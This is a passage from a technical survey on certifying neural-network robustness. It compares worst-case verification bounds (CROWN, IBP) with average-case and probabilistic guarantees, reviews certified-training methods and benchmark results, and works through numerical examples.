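The third premise is easy to violate, because Gaussian noise has no maximum size. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 3σ contains any single noisy value 99.7% of the time, but it contains the whole noisy image only about once in 4,000 draws. A ball of radius 4.7σ contains the whole image in just over 99% of draws. A certificate at that radius limits the error rate under the noise to less than 1%, but it gives no lower bound on the mean margin unless the margin outside the ball also has a lower bound.

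#### Two gaps

The distance from the bound to the mean splits into two parts:

mean − L = (minimum − L) + (mean − minimum).

The first part is the relaxation gap. The second depends on the network and the distribution but not on the verifier.

In the running example, g(x) = x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|). Under uniform inputs, x₁ averages 0 and the larger of |x₁| and |x₂| averages 2/3, so g averages 2/3. With c = 2.5, CROWN's lower bound on c − g(x) is −0.5, the true minimum is 0.5 and the mean is 1.83. The relaxation gap is therefore 1, and the gap between the minimum and the mean is 1.33.

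Tighter relaxations and branching can close only the first gap. Splitting the example into three cases raised the bound to 0.5, which is the highest it can go. The second gap depends on the input distribution. If the input is equally likely to be any of the four corners of the square, the mean margin is 1.5 and the gap is 1. If the input always lies on the right edge, where g is 2, the gap is zero.

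### Averaging the linear bound before minimizing it

The inequality above starts from a single number, but CROWN computes more than that. Before concretization it has a linear function with m(x) ≥ w·x + b at every x in S. Averaging both sides gives

mean of m(x) ≥ w·(mean of x) + b.

The right-hand side depends on the inputs only through their mean. If the noise averages to zero, the mean input is x₀ and the right-hand side is w·x₀ + b, which is ε‖w‖q higher than the bound from concretization.

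In the running example, g ≤ x₁ + 2 and x₁ averages 0, so the mean of g is at most 2. The true mean is 2/3. With c = 2.5, the average margin is at least 0.5, even though the pointwise lower bound of −0.5 is too low to certify every point. Bounding the mean takes one extra weighted sum. The α,β-CROWN interface that Li and colleagues describe can return the coefficients of the linear bounds.

Averaging does not remove the relaxation error. The upper lines exceed g by 1.33 on average over the square, which is why the proven 0.5 is so far below the true 1.83. Cutting the square into pieces and averaging the linear bounds for each piece reduces the error quickly. For example, on the half with x₂ ≥ 0, the upper lines give g ≤ x₁ + x₂/3 + 4/3, a bound that averages 1.5, and the other half is its mirror image. The table shows the margins for c = 2.5.

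| Pieces of the square | Bound on the smallest margin | Bound on the mean margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, cut along x₂ = 0 | −0.17 | 1.0 |
| 4, cut along both axes | 0 | 1.5 |
| True value | 0.5 | 1.83 |

With four pieces the worst-case proof still fails, while the bound on the mean is within 0.34 of the truth.

The best relaxation for the minimum also need not be the best one for the mean. The lower bound on g was α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂), and its minimum ranges from −2 to 0 depending on the slopes α₁ and α₂. Its mean under uniform inputs is 0 for every choice of slopes, so optimizing them can raise the minimum but leaves the mean unchanged.

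A positive average margin does not imply that most inputs are correct. If the margin is 10 on 40% of the inputs and −1 on the rest, its mean is 3.4 and the error rate is 60%. For error rates, the linear bound is more useful before averaging. In the example, 0.5 − x₁ is positive whenever x₁ < 0.5, so the network classifies at least 75% of uniform inputs correctly. (In fact it classifies all of them correctly.)

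Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018) apply this observation in *PROVEN*, which takes the linear bounds from CROWN or a similar algorithm and computes how often the lower bound is positive when the input noise follows a known distribution. Accepting a probability of 99.99% instead of certainty raised the certified radius by up to 78.9% on small networks and 32.8% on large ones. Other methods are designed for random inputs from the start. For example, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) derive guaranteed bounds on the whole output distribution in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*.

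### The effect of many inputs

The minimum and the mean are fairly close with two inputs but can be very far apart with thousands, even for a linear score. If a score adds up 3,072 inputs with a weight of 1 each, and every input can change by at most ε, the worst change in the score is 3,072ε. Linear bounds are exact for a linear score, so the relaxation gap is zero.

Now let the changes be independent and uniform between −ε and ε. Each has a standard deviation of ε/√3, so their sum has a standard deviation of

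ε·√(3,072/3) = 32ε.

The worst case is therefore 96 standard deviations from the mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded quantities, limits how often the sum comes anywhere near it. For n such changes,

P(sum ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2nε²)).

For half the worst shift, t = nε/2, the bound is e^(−n/8) = e^(−384), or about 10⁻¹⁶⁷. Even a shift of 320ε, about a tenth of the worst, has a probability below one in 17 million.

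Equal weights are the most extreme case. In general, the worst shift is √3·‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ standard deviations. With 3,072 inputs, this is about 77 for weights drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. It is about 1.7 if a single weight dominates.

These probabilities also depend heavily on the noise being independent across input values. Suppose the noise brightens or darkens the whole image by one random amount, uniform between −ε and ε. Each input value has the same distribution as before, and the average shift is still zero. But the total shift is now 3,072 times the random amount, so it reaches half the worst shift with probability 25%.

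#### What happens in real networks

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) calculated that a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs is at least 15 times more robust to uniform random noise than to adversarial noise.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the comparison to nonlinear classifiers. They compared the ℓ2 length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label with the ℓ2 distance needed to change it in a random direction. The decision boundary is the surface where two classes have equal scores. If it is flat, the shortest path to it is perpendicular. A random direction in d dimensions typically has a component of only about 1/√d along that perpendicular, so the boundary is roughly √d times as far away in that direction. They proved that this factor also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature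 is small enough.

The theorem also covers partly random perturbations, where an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor then falls to about √(d/m). If m is 1% of d, the factor is only about 10, whatever the size of the image. On four image classifiers, the average distances were within 10% of this prediction for every m tested, from d down to 1% of d. A network that withstands random noise may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who can choose perturbations only within a small random subspace.

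For random noise alone, the flat-boundary picture can be too optimistic. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, considered an image at distance r from a flat boundary and noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius R around it. They proved that the noise crosses the boundary with probability at most

½(1 − r²/R²)^(n/2).

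For n = 3,072 and noise up to ten times the distance to the boundary, this is about one in ten million.

They then tested networks that each distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10. An attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. To each of these images they applied 2,000 random perturbations, drawn from a ball with a multiple of the attack's length as its radius. At twice the length, at least one perturbation changed the label for 0.17% of the images. At five times it did so for 2.6%, and at ten times for 41%. (These figures are medians over several pairs of classes.)

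Most images withstood noise five times as long as a successful attack, as the theory suggests. But at ten times the length, the formula predicts a label change for at most 0.02% of the images, even with 2,000 attempts each. The excess may arise because the boundaries bend toward the images in places, or because the attacks overestimated the distance to the boundary. Either would have a large effect, since the distance enters the formula through a power of 1,536. Probabilities such as e^(−384) are correct for the linear score but may be far too small for a trained network.

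### Three hard cases

Simple extreme cases show which conclusions the inequality supports.

A classifier could ignore its input and always give "cat" a score of 1 and every other class a score of 0. Around any picture of a cat, the margin is exactly 1, and even IBP certifies that exact value at any radius. The minimum margin equals the mean, so the inequality holds with equality. On a test set with ten equally common classes, however, the classifier is right 10% of the time. The certified bound applies to the average over perturbations of one image, not to the average over different images, which the next section covers.

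The opposite case is a network that fails at a single point. On the same square as before, let the margin be

m(x) = |x₁| + |x₂|,

which four ReLUs can compute, since |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t). The margin is zero at the centre and positive everywhere else. The specification is false, so no sound verifier can certify it. Yet the mean margin under uniform inputs is 1, and a random input hits the failing point with probability zero.

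Subtracting 0.01 from this margin makes the failure a proper misclassification on a small diamond that covers 1/20,000 of the square. ReLU networks are continuous, so any point with a negative margin is surrounded by a region of negative margins. In high dimensions, such a region can be wide even though a random point almost never lands in it. A cube half as wide as S in each of 3,072 directions fills only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the volume of S, or about 10⁻⁹²⁵.

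In the last case, the margin around test image A is 0.1 everywhere, which a verifier certifies, and the margin around test image B behaves like the running example with c = 2.5. CROWN's bound for B is −0.5, so B has no certificate. But B's smallest margin is 0.5 and its mean is 1.83, both higher than A's, so B lacks a certificate only because the relaxation is loose.

Lowering c to 1.9 gives B real counterexamples. Its smallest margin is −0.1, its mean margin is 1.23, and the network misclassifies about 2.6% of inputs sampled uniformly around it. B still has a higher mean margin than A but now has a higher error rate. In general, an uncertified input can have a higher mean margin than a certified one, but it can never have a lower error rate on its perturbation set, because the certified input's rate is zero.

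### When the worst case is the right question

Security against an attacker depends on the worst case. Brau and colleagues trace the systematic study of worst-case perturbations to a security question raised by the work of Battista Biggio and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can evade a trained classifier by solving a minimization problem to find a malicious input. Such an attacker chooses the input with the lowest margin rather than drawing inputs at random, so the average margin over the attacker's inputs equals the minimum. A probability of 10⁻¹⁶⁷ under random noise offers no protection, because the attacker can compute the rare input directly.

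Good average behaviour can hide a classifier's vulnerability to attacks. Sutton and colleagues consider it dangerous for a classifier to resist random noise but not attacks, because its performance looks excellent in testing. In their experiments, adding random noise during training hardly reduced the success of attacks but greatly reduced accuracy.

The worst case can also matter when there is no attacker. In their stability proofs for controllers, Li and colleagues require the energy-like function V to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step, from every state in a region, so after t steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. A single state where V falls by less than that fraction can invalidate this bound.

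A system has a single number x as its state and 0 as its target. Its controller halves x at each step, except when x is between 0.99 and 1.01, where it sets x to 1. The function V = x² falls in almost every state, and its average change over all states from 0 to 8 is clearly negative. But a system that starts at 8 moves to 4, then 2, then 1, and stays there. A uniform average over states gives little weight to the interval around 1, although this system ends up spending all its time there.

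Safety conditions are also worst-case conditions. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, count a controlled system as safe only if it reaches its goal from every initial state and never enters an unsafe state at any time step. Such strictness also matters because a controller acts many times. If a controller takes ten steps per second and has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, it has a 97% chance of failing at least once within an hour.

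### When an average is the better question

Many disturbances, such as sensor noise and dust on a lens, are not chosen to make a network fail. A criterion that considers only the input with the lowest margin may therefore reject a network for a failure that will never occur. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training against worst-case perturbations as overly conservative and ordinary average-case training as accurate but brittle. It proposes robustness to most perturbations instead of all. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly point out that many applications only need the risk of an error to stay below an acceptable threshold.

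Their benchmark compares 229 models under both kinds of criterion. The table shows three of them, all ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks. The benchmark reports accuracy under noise only for images that a network classifies correctly without noise. The last two columns convert this to a share of all test images, counting the others as errors.

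| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Uniform noise, radius 0.03 | Uniform noise, radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| On adversarial examples | 83.8% | 46.3% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

Under weak random noise, the network trained with noise is the best of the three and nearly ten percentage points more accurate than the adversarially trained network, but it is useless against the attacks. Under the stronger noise, the adversarially trained network is the best against both the noise and the attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples generally made correctly classified images more resistant to random noise as well, while most training aimed at random noise gave little protection from attacks.

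An average-case result depends on the distribution it assumes. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) repeatedly add Gaussian noise to the inputs and report an upper bound on a network's mean squared error that holds with 95% probability. The method works for any network that one can run, without access to its weights, but the result applies only to that type and amount of noise. The change from independent pixel noise to a common shift in brightness raised a probability from below 10⁻¹⁶⁷ to 25%, even though the distribution of each single pixel stayed the same.

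A certificate assumes no distribution over perturbations, which is the best argument for certification outside security. But it does assume a perturbation set, usually a ball around the input. A ball that is too small excludes perturbations that happen in practice, and one that is too large includes perturbations that never occur naturally. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) concludes that existing robustness metrics often disagree because each captures only part of robustness.

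When attacks and random noise both occur, the choice of network depends on how common and how harmful the attacks are. In the table, with noise of radius 0.03 and all errors equally harmful, the network trained with noise makes fewer errors overall if attackers control less than about 17% of the images. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the adversarially trained network is better once attackers control about 0.2% of the images. Both thresholds assume that AutoAttack's results are the true worst case. A stronger attack might fool the adversarially trained network more often, which would raise both thresholds.

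## Training for certificates and its cost in accuracy

Training on adversarial examples makes a network harder to attack, but it rarely makes the network easy to certify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way for ε = 2/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 72.4%, but α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds. It also certified none for an MNIST classifier with 93.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3. Ordinarily trained networks usually do no better. For example, linear bounds certified none of the test sentences for the LSTM.

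Neither kind of training favours weights that are easy to bound. To see how much the weights matter, let the weight on x₂ in the running example be a instead of 1:

g(x) = max(0, x₁ + a·x₂) + max(0, x₁ − a·x₂).

For every a between 0 and 1, the true maximum of g on the square is 2. IBP's upper bound is 2 + 2a and CROWN's is 2 + a. With c = 2.5, the network is robust for all of these weights, but CROWN certifies it only when a is below 0.5, and IBP only when a is below 0.25. Lowering a makes the certificate possible but also makes the network respond less to x₂. At x₁ = 0, for instance, g equals a|x₂|. The network may therefore lose accuracy if x₂ helps to distinguish the classes.

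### Minimizing an upper bound on the loss

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to minimize a loss, usually the cross-entropy

loss = ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ)),

where mⱼ is the margin against rival j. Robust training aims to minimize the highest loss in each image's perturbation set, which is as hard to compute as the smallest margin. Since the loss falls whenever a margin rises, inserting certified lower bounds on the margins gives an upper bound on the loss:

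loss found by an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss at the certified bounds.

In the original running example with c = 3.5, the loss is 0.03 at the centre of the square and 0.20 at the worst point. The upper bound on the loss is 0.47 with CROWN and 0.97 with IBP. Adversarial training minimizes the worst-case loss, the left side of the inequality, while certified training minimizes the upper bound, the right side. Both use gradient descent, which works for certified training because the bounds can be differentiated with respect to the weights.

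Gowal and colleagues trained with interval bounds, using the objective

κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (IBP loss).

The intervals of an untrained network are very wide, which makes training unstable. The method therefore starts with κ = 1 and a small ε, then gradually lowers κ and raises ε. This schedule originally took hundreds of passes through the data, but later researchers shortened it with better starting weights and additional regularization.

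Training for certificates can reduce clean accuracy only slightly. IBP training raised the certified accuracy of Xu and colleagues' transformer against up to six word replacements from 38.7% to 76.6%, while its clean accuracy fell from 82.0% to 78.4%.

### CROWN-IBP and loss fusion

Training can also use CROWN-IBP's bounds, sometimes shifting gradually to pure IBP bounds. CROWN-IBP's backward pass needs a separate row of coefficients for every rival class, so its computation grows with the number of classes.

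Loss fusion, which Xu and colleagues introduced, removes this dependence by treating the loss as part of the network. The cross-entropy is the logarithm of

S = 1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ),

which is a single number however many classes there are. One backward pass gives an upper bound on S, and its logarithm bounds the loss. (The paper's text calls this a lower bound on S, but the argument needs an upper one.)

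Fusion can also tighten the bound. Suppose two rivals have margins 1 + x and 1 − x, with x in [−1, 1]. Each margin can fall to 0, so bounding them separately gives a loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, but they cannot both be 0 at the same x. If t is the negative of either margin, it lies in [−2, 0], where exp(t) is at most the chord 1 + 0.432t. Using this chord for both rivals cancels the x terms and gives S ≤ 2.135, so the loss is at most 0.76, which is the exact worst case. Xu and colleagues proved that, with the same bounds on the margins, fusion never gives a looser result.

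On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training data with a seven-layer convolutional network took 12 seconds for ordinary training and 22 seconds for IBP. Training with a backward pass took 56 seconds without fusion and 33 seconds with it. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the version without fusion ran out of memory on all four architectures, while training with fusion took 2.9 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training. Fusion also made it possible to train on a reduced-size ImageNet with 1,000 classes, but the network reached only 16.2% clean accuracy and 8.7% certified accuracy at ε = 1/255.

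### Small boxes and mixed losses

Recent methods no longer require the training loss to be a valid upper bound. The certificates still hold because a separate, sound verifier checks the finished network.

SABR first runs an attack, then computes interval bounds only on a small box around the point the attack found. The box has half-width τε, with τ between 0 and 1, and lies inside the perturbation set. In the running example with τ = 0.1, if the attack finds the maximum at (1, 0), the box is centred at (0.9, 0) and IBP's upper bound on g is 2.2, compared with 4 over the whole square and a true maximum of 2. But if a poor attack leads to a box centred at (−0.9, 0), the bound is 0, which is below the true maximum.

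MTL-IBP mixes the two sides of the earlier inequality:

α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (loss found by an attack).

Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, replaces the attack loss with a comparison to a teacher, a network they had already trained on adversarial examples. The new network is trained to give the attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. An ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the margin widens, but the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10%, the target margin between their logits is ln 9, or about 2.2.

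The weight on the IBP loss, α, can be very small. On Tiny ImageNet, Melis and colleagues varied it from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once α was too small to keep the network easy to bound.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that tighter relaxations were worse for training, even though they certify more images on a fixed network. They trained the same MNIST network with five relaxations and certified each trained network at ε = 0.3 with the relaxation used to train it. The tightness score measures how much each relaxation certifies on an ordinarily trained network across a range of radii.

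| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The second method, hBox, uses intervals only for unstable neurons and tracks everything else exactly. It certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network, so its best possible score is at least as high as IBP's. Its lower score after training therefore means that gradient descent found worse weights.

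Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes. One is discontinuity. Consider the output

y = max(0, x + w) + 1, for x in [−1, 1],

where w is a trainable weight. For w ≤ 0, CROWN's area rule picks the lower line with slope 0 and the lower bound on y is 1. For w > 0, the rule picks slope 1 and the bound is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w passes zero, although the true minimum stays at 1. At w = 0.1, the gradient indicates that a larger w will raise the bound. Moving slightly more than 0.1 the other way would raise it to 1 at once, but nothing in the gradient reveals this.

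The other cause is sensitivity, meaning how irregularly the bound changes with the weights. If the first layer's weights move in a fixed direction, IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly. CROWN and Fast-Lin use the slope u/(u − l), a ratio of two quantities that both depend on the weights, and each layer combines many such ratios. With two hidden layers and 100 neurons per layer, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. IBP avoids both sensitivity and discontinuity, whereas Fast-Lin is sensitive, hBox is discontinuous, and CROWN is both.

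Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP to isolate the effect of discontinuity. Widening every interval by 1 on each side before each ReLU gave a certified accuracy of 80.0%. They then let the widening vary between 0 and 1 with sudden jumps, which is always at least as tight as widening by 1. Certified accuracy was 81.8% with a jump at every whole number, but with a jump at every thousandth it averaged 57.0% over four runs that varied widely. They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but most changes that improved one property damaged another, and none of the modified versions beat IBP.

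Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested the explanation by smoothing the loss. They averaged it over small random changes to the weights, which turns jumps into slopes and flattens minor local optima. In the one-weight example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 changes the slope at w = 0.1 from +1 to −0.82, so gradient steps now lead toward the higher bound. One of their comparisons gave these certified accuracies:

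| Relaxation | Ordinary gradients | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.71% |
| CROWN | 90.04% | 91.88% |

With smoothing, the tightest relaxation trains the best network, which is strong evidence that the paradox comes from optimization. The gain over ordinary IBP training is a modest 0.65 percentage points, and the leading methods still use interval bounds. Too much noise flattens the loss completely, so the amount needs careful tuning.

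### Reading a results table

A typical results table gives three accuracies for each network. Xu and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network of 2020, trained with loss fusion for ε = 8/255, is a historical example. The test set has 10,000 images.

| Measure | Accuracy | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.29% | 4,629 |
| Under attack | 35.69% | 3,569 |
| Certified | 33.38% | 3,338 |

An attack found adversarial examples for 1,060 of the correctly classified images, and 231 remain undecided. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 33.38% and 35.69%, so a better verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most 2.31 points. The loss in clean accuracy is much larger, since the ordinary ResNet-18 in the previous section classified 94.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

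### Results in 2025 and 2026

The next table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy for recent ReLU networks. CTBench is a 2025 benchmark that retrained several methods in one setup. CC-DIST also learns from a teacher, but it copies the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities. The retuned networks come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). The last two rows cover the networks used in the certified-training benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026, with figures reported by Ladner and colleagues. All six of these networks were trained with MTL-IBP.

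| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP in CTBench | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| VNN-COMP, standard width | 83.54% / 66.04% | 57.19% / 35.49% | 41.21% / 27.81% |
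| VNN-COMP, wide | 85.37% / 60.28% | 57.74% / 34.60% | 41.89% / 28.35% |

At ε = 8/255, the highest certified accuracy in the table is only about 2.5 points above the 2020 result. Differences of a few tenths of a point in this column mean little, because Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points between training runs that differed only in their random seeds. SortNet, a specialized architecture whose outputs can never change by more than its inputs do, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at this radius, higher than any network in the table. Its clean accuracy is 54.84%, slightly below CC-DIST and the two VNN-COMP networks.

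The wide network's certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 is much lower than the standard network's, but the gap may be due to the verifier. α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.33% of the wide network's images and 6.58% of the standard network's. Robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one, so the certified figures do not show which is more robust.

Kaulen and colleagues also tested the effect of tuning by searching automatically over settings such as the learning rate, the schedule and the loss weights. For CROWN-IBP at ε = 8/255, this raised clean accuracy from 46.29% in 2020 to 55.11%, and raised certified accuracy slightly, to 33.77%. Plain IBP reached 50.98% clean and 35.35% certified accuracy, close to the newest methods. Much of the apparent progress since 2020 at this radius therefore came from better tuning. At the smaller radii, SABR and MTL-IBP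 kept a clear lead.

### From test images to the population

Certified accuracy is the fraction of test images that the verifier certifies. Each certificate covers the worst case in that image's perturbation set, so certified accuracy is also a lower bound on accuracy under any noise that stays within those sets.

The average over a test set is an estimate for the whole population of images from the same source. If p is the share of that population that the verifier would certify, Hoeffding's inequality for n independent images gives

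P(certified accuracy on the test set ≥ p + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t = √(ln 20/(2n)), which is 0.012 for n = 10,000. With 95% confidence, then, the test figure is at most 1.2 percentage points too high, and p for the 2020 network is at least about 32.2%. The calculation holds for any distribution of images, but only if the test images come from the same distribution as the images in use. Certified accuracy may be much lower on photographs from a different camera or with a different mix of classes.

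The inequality also requires that the network was not chosen by its score on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues report that tuning on the test set is common in this field, and they did so too to make their results comparable. They tried 300 configurations per benchmark. If they had fixed all 300 in advance, the margin for the best one would grow from 1.2 to 2.1 points. But their search chose each new configuration based on earlier scores, so even the wider margin does not strictly apply. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate images for tuning, the results were almost always worse.

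### Is the loss of clean accuracy unavoidable?

One side of this dispute bases its argument on overlap between classes. If the same input can belong to two classes, even the best possible classifier makes some errors, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. Requiring robustness increases the overlap, because the classifier must assign an input's label to every point in its perturbation set. If two inputs from different classes are less than 2ε apart, their perturbation sets intersect and no classifier can be robustly correct on both.

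This limits robust accuracy, but it forces a loss of clean accuracy only if the inputs are within ε of each other. Suppose 90% of inputs are at 0 and belong to class A, 10% are at 0.5 and belong to class B, and ε = 1. A classifier with its boundary at 0.25 has a clean accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of 0%. A classifier that is robust at 0 must also assign 0.5 to class A, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 90%. No training method can make a classifier robust at 0 without this loss of clean accuracy. How often this happens with photographs depends on the true distribution of each class, which researchers can only estimate.

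The other side attributes the loss of accuracy to present methods, and the teachers in Melis and colleagues' experiments support this view. At ε = 8/255, the teacher had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. The certifiable network trained from it had 53.69% clean accuracy and 36.69% under AutoAttack. If the attack results are close to the true robust accuracies, the teacher is better on both measures, and robustness alone does not explain the 20-point loss of clean accuracy. The additional loss comes from making the network easy to verify. The retuned CROWN-IBP network gained almost nine points of clean accuracy without losing certified accuracy, which also suggests that earlier methods lost more accuracy than necessary.

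Interval bounds do not impose a fixed limit in principle either. A 2020 theorem by Maximilian Baader and colleagues shows that networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The theorem does not guarantee that such a network is small or that gradient descent can find it.

The loss of clean accuracy also varies between tasks. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, AD-CERT lost 0.58 points relative to its teacher and certified 93.98% of the images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it lost 9.46 points. Overlapping classes may account for part of the loss at 8/255, but the teacher's results suggest that most of it comes from the training methods. The main uncertainty is the teacher's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower the measured 41.99% and no verifier has certified it.

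## Methods that bound or estimate averages

Certified training changes a network until a worst-case proof succeeds. The alternative is to leave the network unchanged and study its accuracy or mean output when the inputs follow a known distribution. Some methods prove bounds on either average. Others give bounds that hold with a stated confidence, such as 99%, and some of the newest give an estimate with no guarantee for the particular network.

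The running example with c = 1.9 is small enough to solve exactly. The network is wrong wherever g exceeds 1.9. This region consists of a trapezium of area 0.0975 where both neurons are on and two triangles of area 0.0025 each where only one is on. The square has area 4, so the network misclassifies 2.56% of uniformly distributed inputs.

### Proven bounds on probabilities

PROVEN, the method of Weng and colleagues, obtains a probability from a single run of CROWN. Since CROWN's two linear functions enclose the margin on S, a random input X in S satisfies

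P(lower function > 0) ≤ P(m(X) > 0) ≤ P(upper function > 0).

The two outer probabilities are easy to bound because a linear function of the input is only a weighted sum. Suppose the noise in each coordinate is independent, averages zero and never exceeds ε. If the lower function has weights w and equals M > 0 at the unperturbed input, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of losing to that rival to

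exp(−M²/(2ε²‖w‖₂²)).

An M of 4.3ε‖w‖₂ is enough to keep the probability at or below 1 in 10,000, while a worst-case certificate needs M to exceed ε‖w‖₁. With 3,072 equal weights, the second threshold is about 13 times the first. The certified radii grew much less than that, by 78.9% at most, probably because PROVEN uses the noise distribution only in the last step. Its pre-activation bounds still cover the worst case, so the lines bounding each neuron loosen as ε grows, as they do in CROWN.

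#### Adding up boxes

Branch and bound can tighten the bounds on a probability just as it tightens the bounds on a minimum. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) divides the input space into boxes and bounds the network's output on each. If the network is certainly right throughout a box, the method adds the box's probability to the lower bound. If the network is certainly wrong throughout, it subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound. It splits the remaining boxes further.

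The table applies this to the running example with c = 1.9, cutting the square only along x₁.

| Range of x₁ | Probability | CROWN's bound on g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 50% | at most 1.33 | correct |
| 0 to 0.5 | 25% | at most 1.80 | correct |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10% | at most 1.85 | correct |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 5% | at most 1.89 | correct |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 7.5% | between 1.60 and 2.09 | undecided |
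| 0.95 to 1 | 2.5% | at least 1.90 | wrong |

These six boxes are enough to prove that the accuracy is between 90% and 97.5%. A different input distribution on the square would change the probability of each box but not the bounds on g, because those hold for every point in the box.

Boetius and colleagues also verify statements that combine several probabilities. Demographic parity, a fairness criterion, can require that a hiring network accept disadvantaged applicants at no less than 80% of the rate for advantaged ones. Suppose the program proves that the acceptance rate is between 42% and 44% for disadvantaged applicants and between 45% and 50% for advantaged ones. The ratio is then at least 42/50, or 84%, so the network meets the criterion. If the limits were too wide to show whether it did, the program would split more boxes.

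Finding the exact probability of failure is at least as hard as deciding whether a failure exists. Even with uniform inputs, the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle rather than finding one. It is still manageable for small networks. In a robustness study of the aircraft collision avoidance networks, the program of Boetius and colleagues took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier program, SpaceScanner. It also took less than a minute to solve fairness problems that FairSquare, another earlier program, could not solve in 15 minutes.

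#### Choosing where to cut

Large boxes that lie entirely on one side of the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs save the most work. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use random samples to look for such boxes. They run the samples through the network, favour those whose outputs are close to the safety threshold, and fit a regression tree to them. The tree is a series of yes/no questions such as "is x₃ below 0.2?", and each of its end points corresponds to a box. CROWN then checks each box, and the program next refines the undecided box with the highest probability. The samples affect only where the boxes are cut, so an unlucky sample wastes time but cannot make the result false.

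The inputs are Gaussian, so the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities. Because Gaussian inputs are unbounded, the program starts from a bounded region that contains more than 99.999% of the probability and counts everything outside it as undecided.

On nine of the collision avoidance networks, Li and colleagues' method left 1.5% to 7.6% of the probability undecided after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, an earlier tool for ReLU networks, left 4.6% to 12.0% undecided after 145 to 747 seconds, but its upper limits were slightly tighter on eight of the nine networks. Both tools' limits are proven, so a user can combine the tighter lower limit from one with the tighter upper limit from the other. For one network, this places the probability of a safe output between 92.4% and 98.0%.

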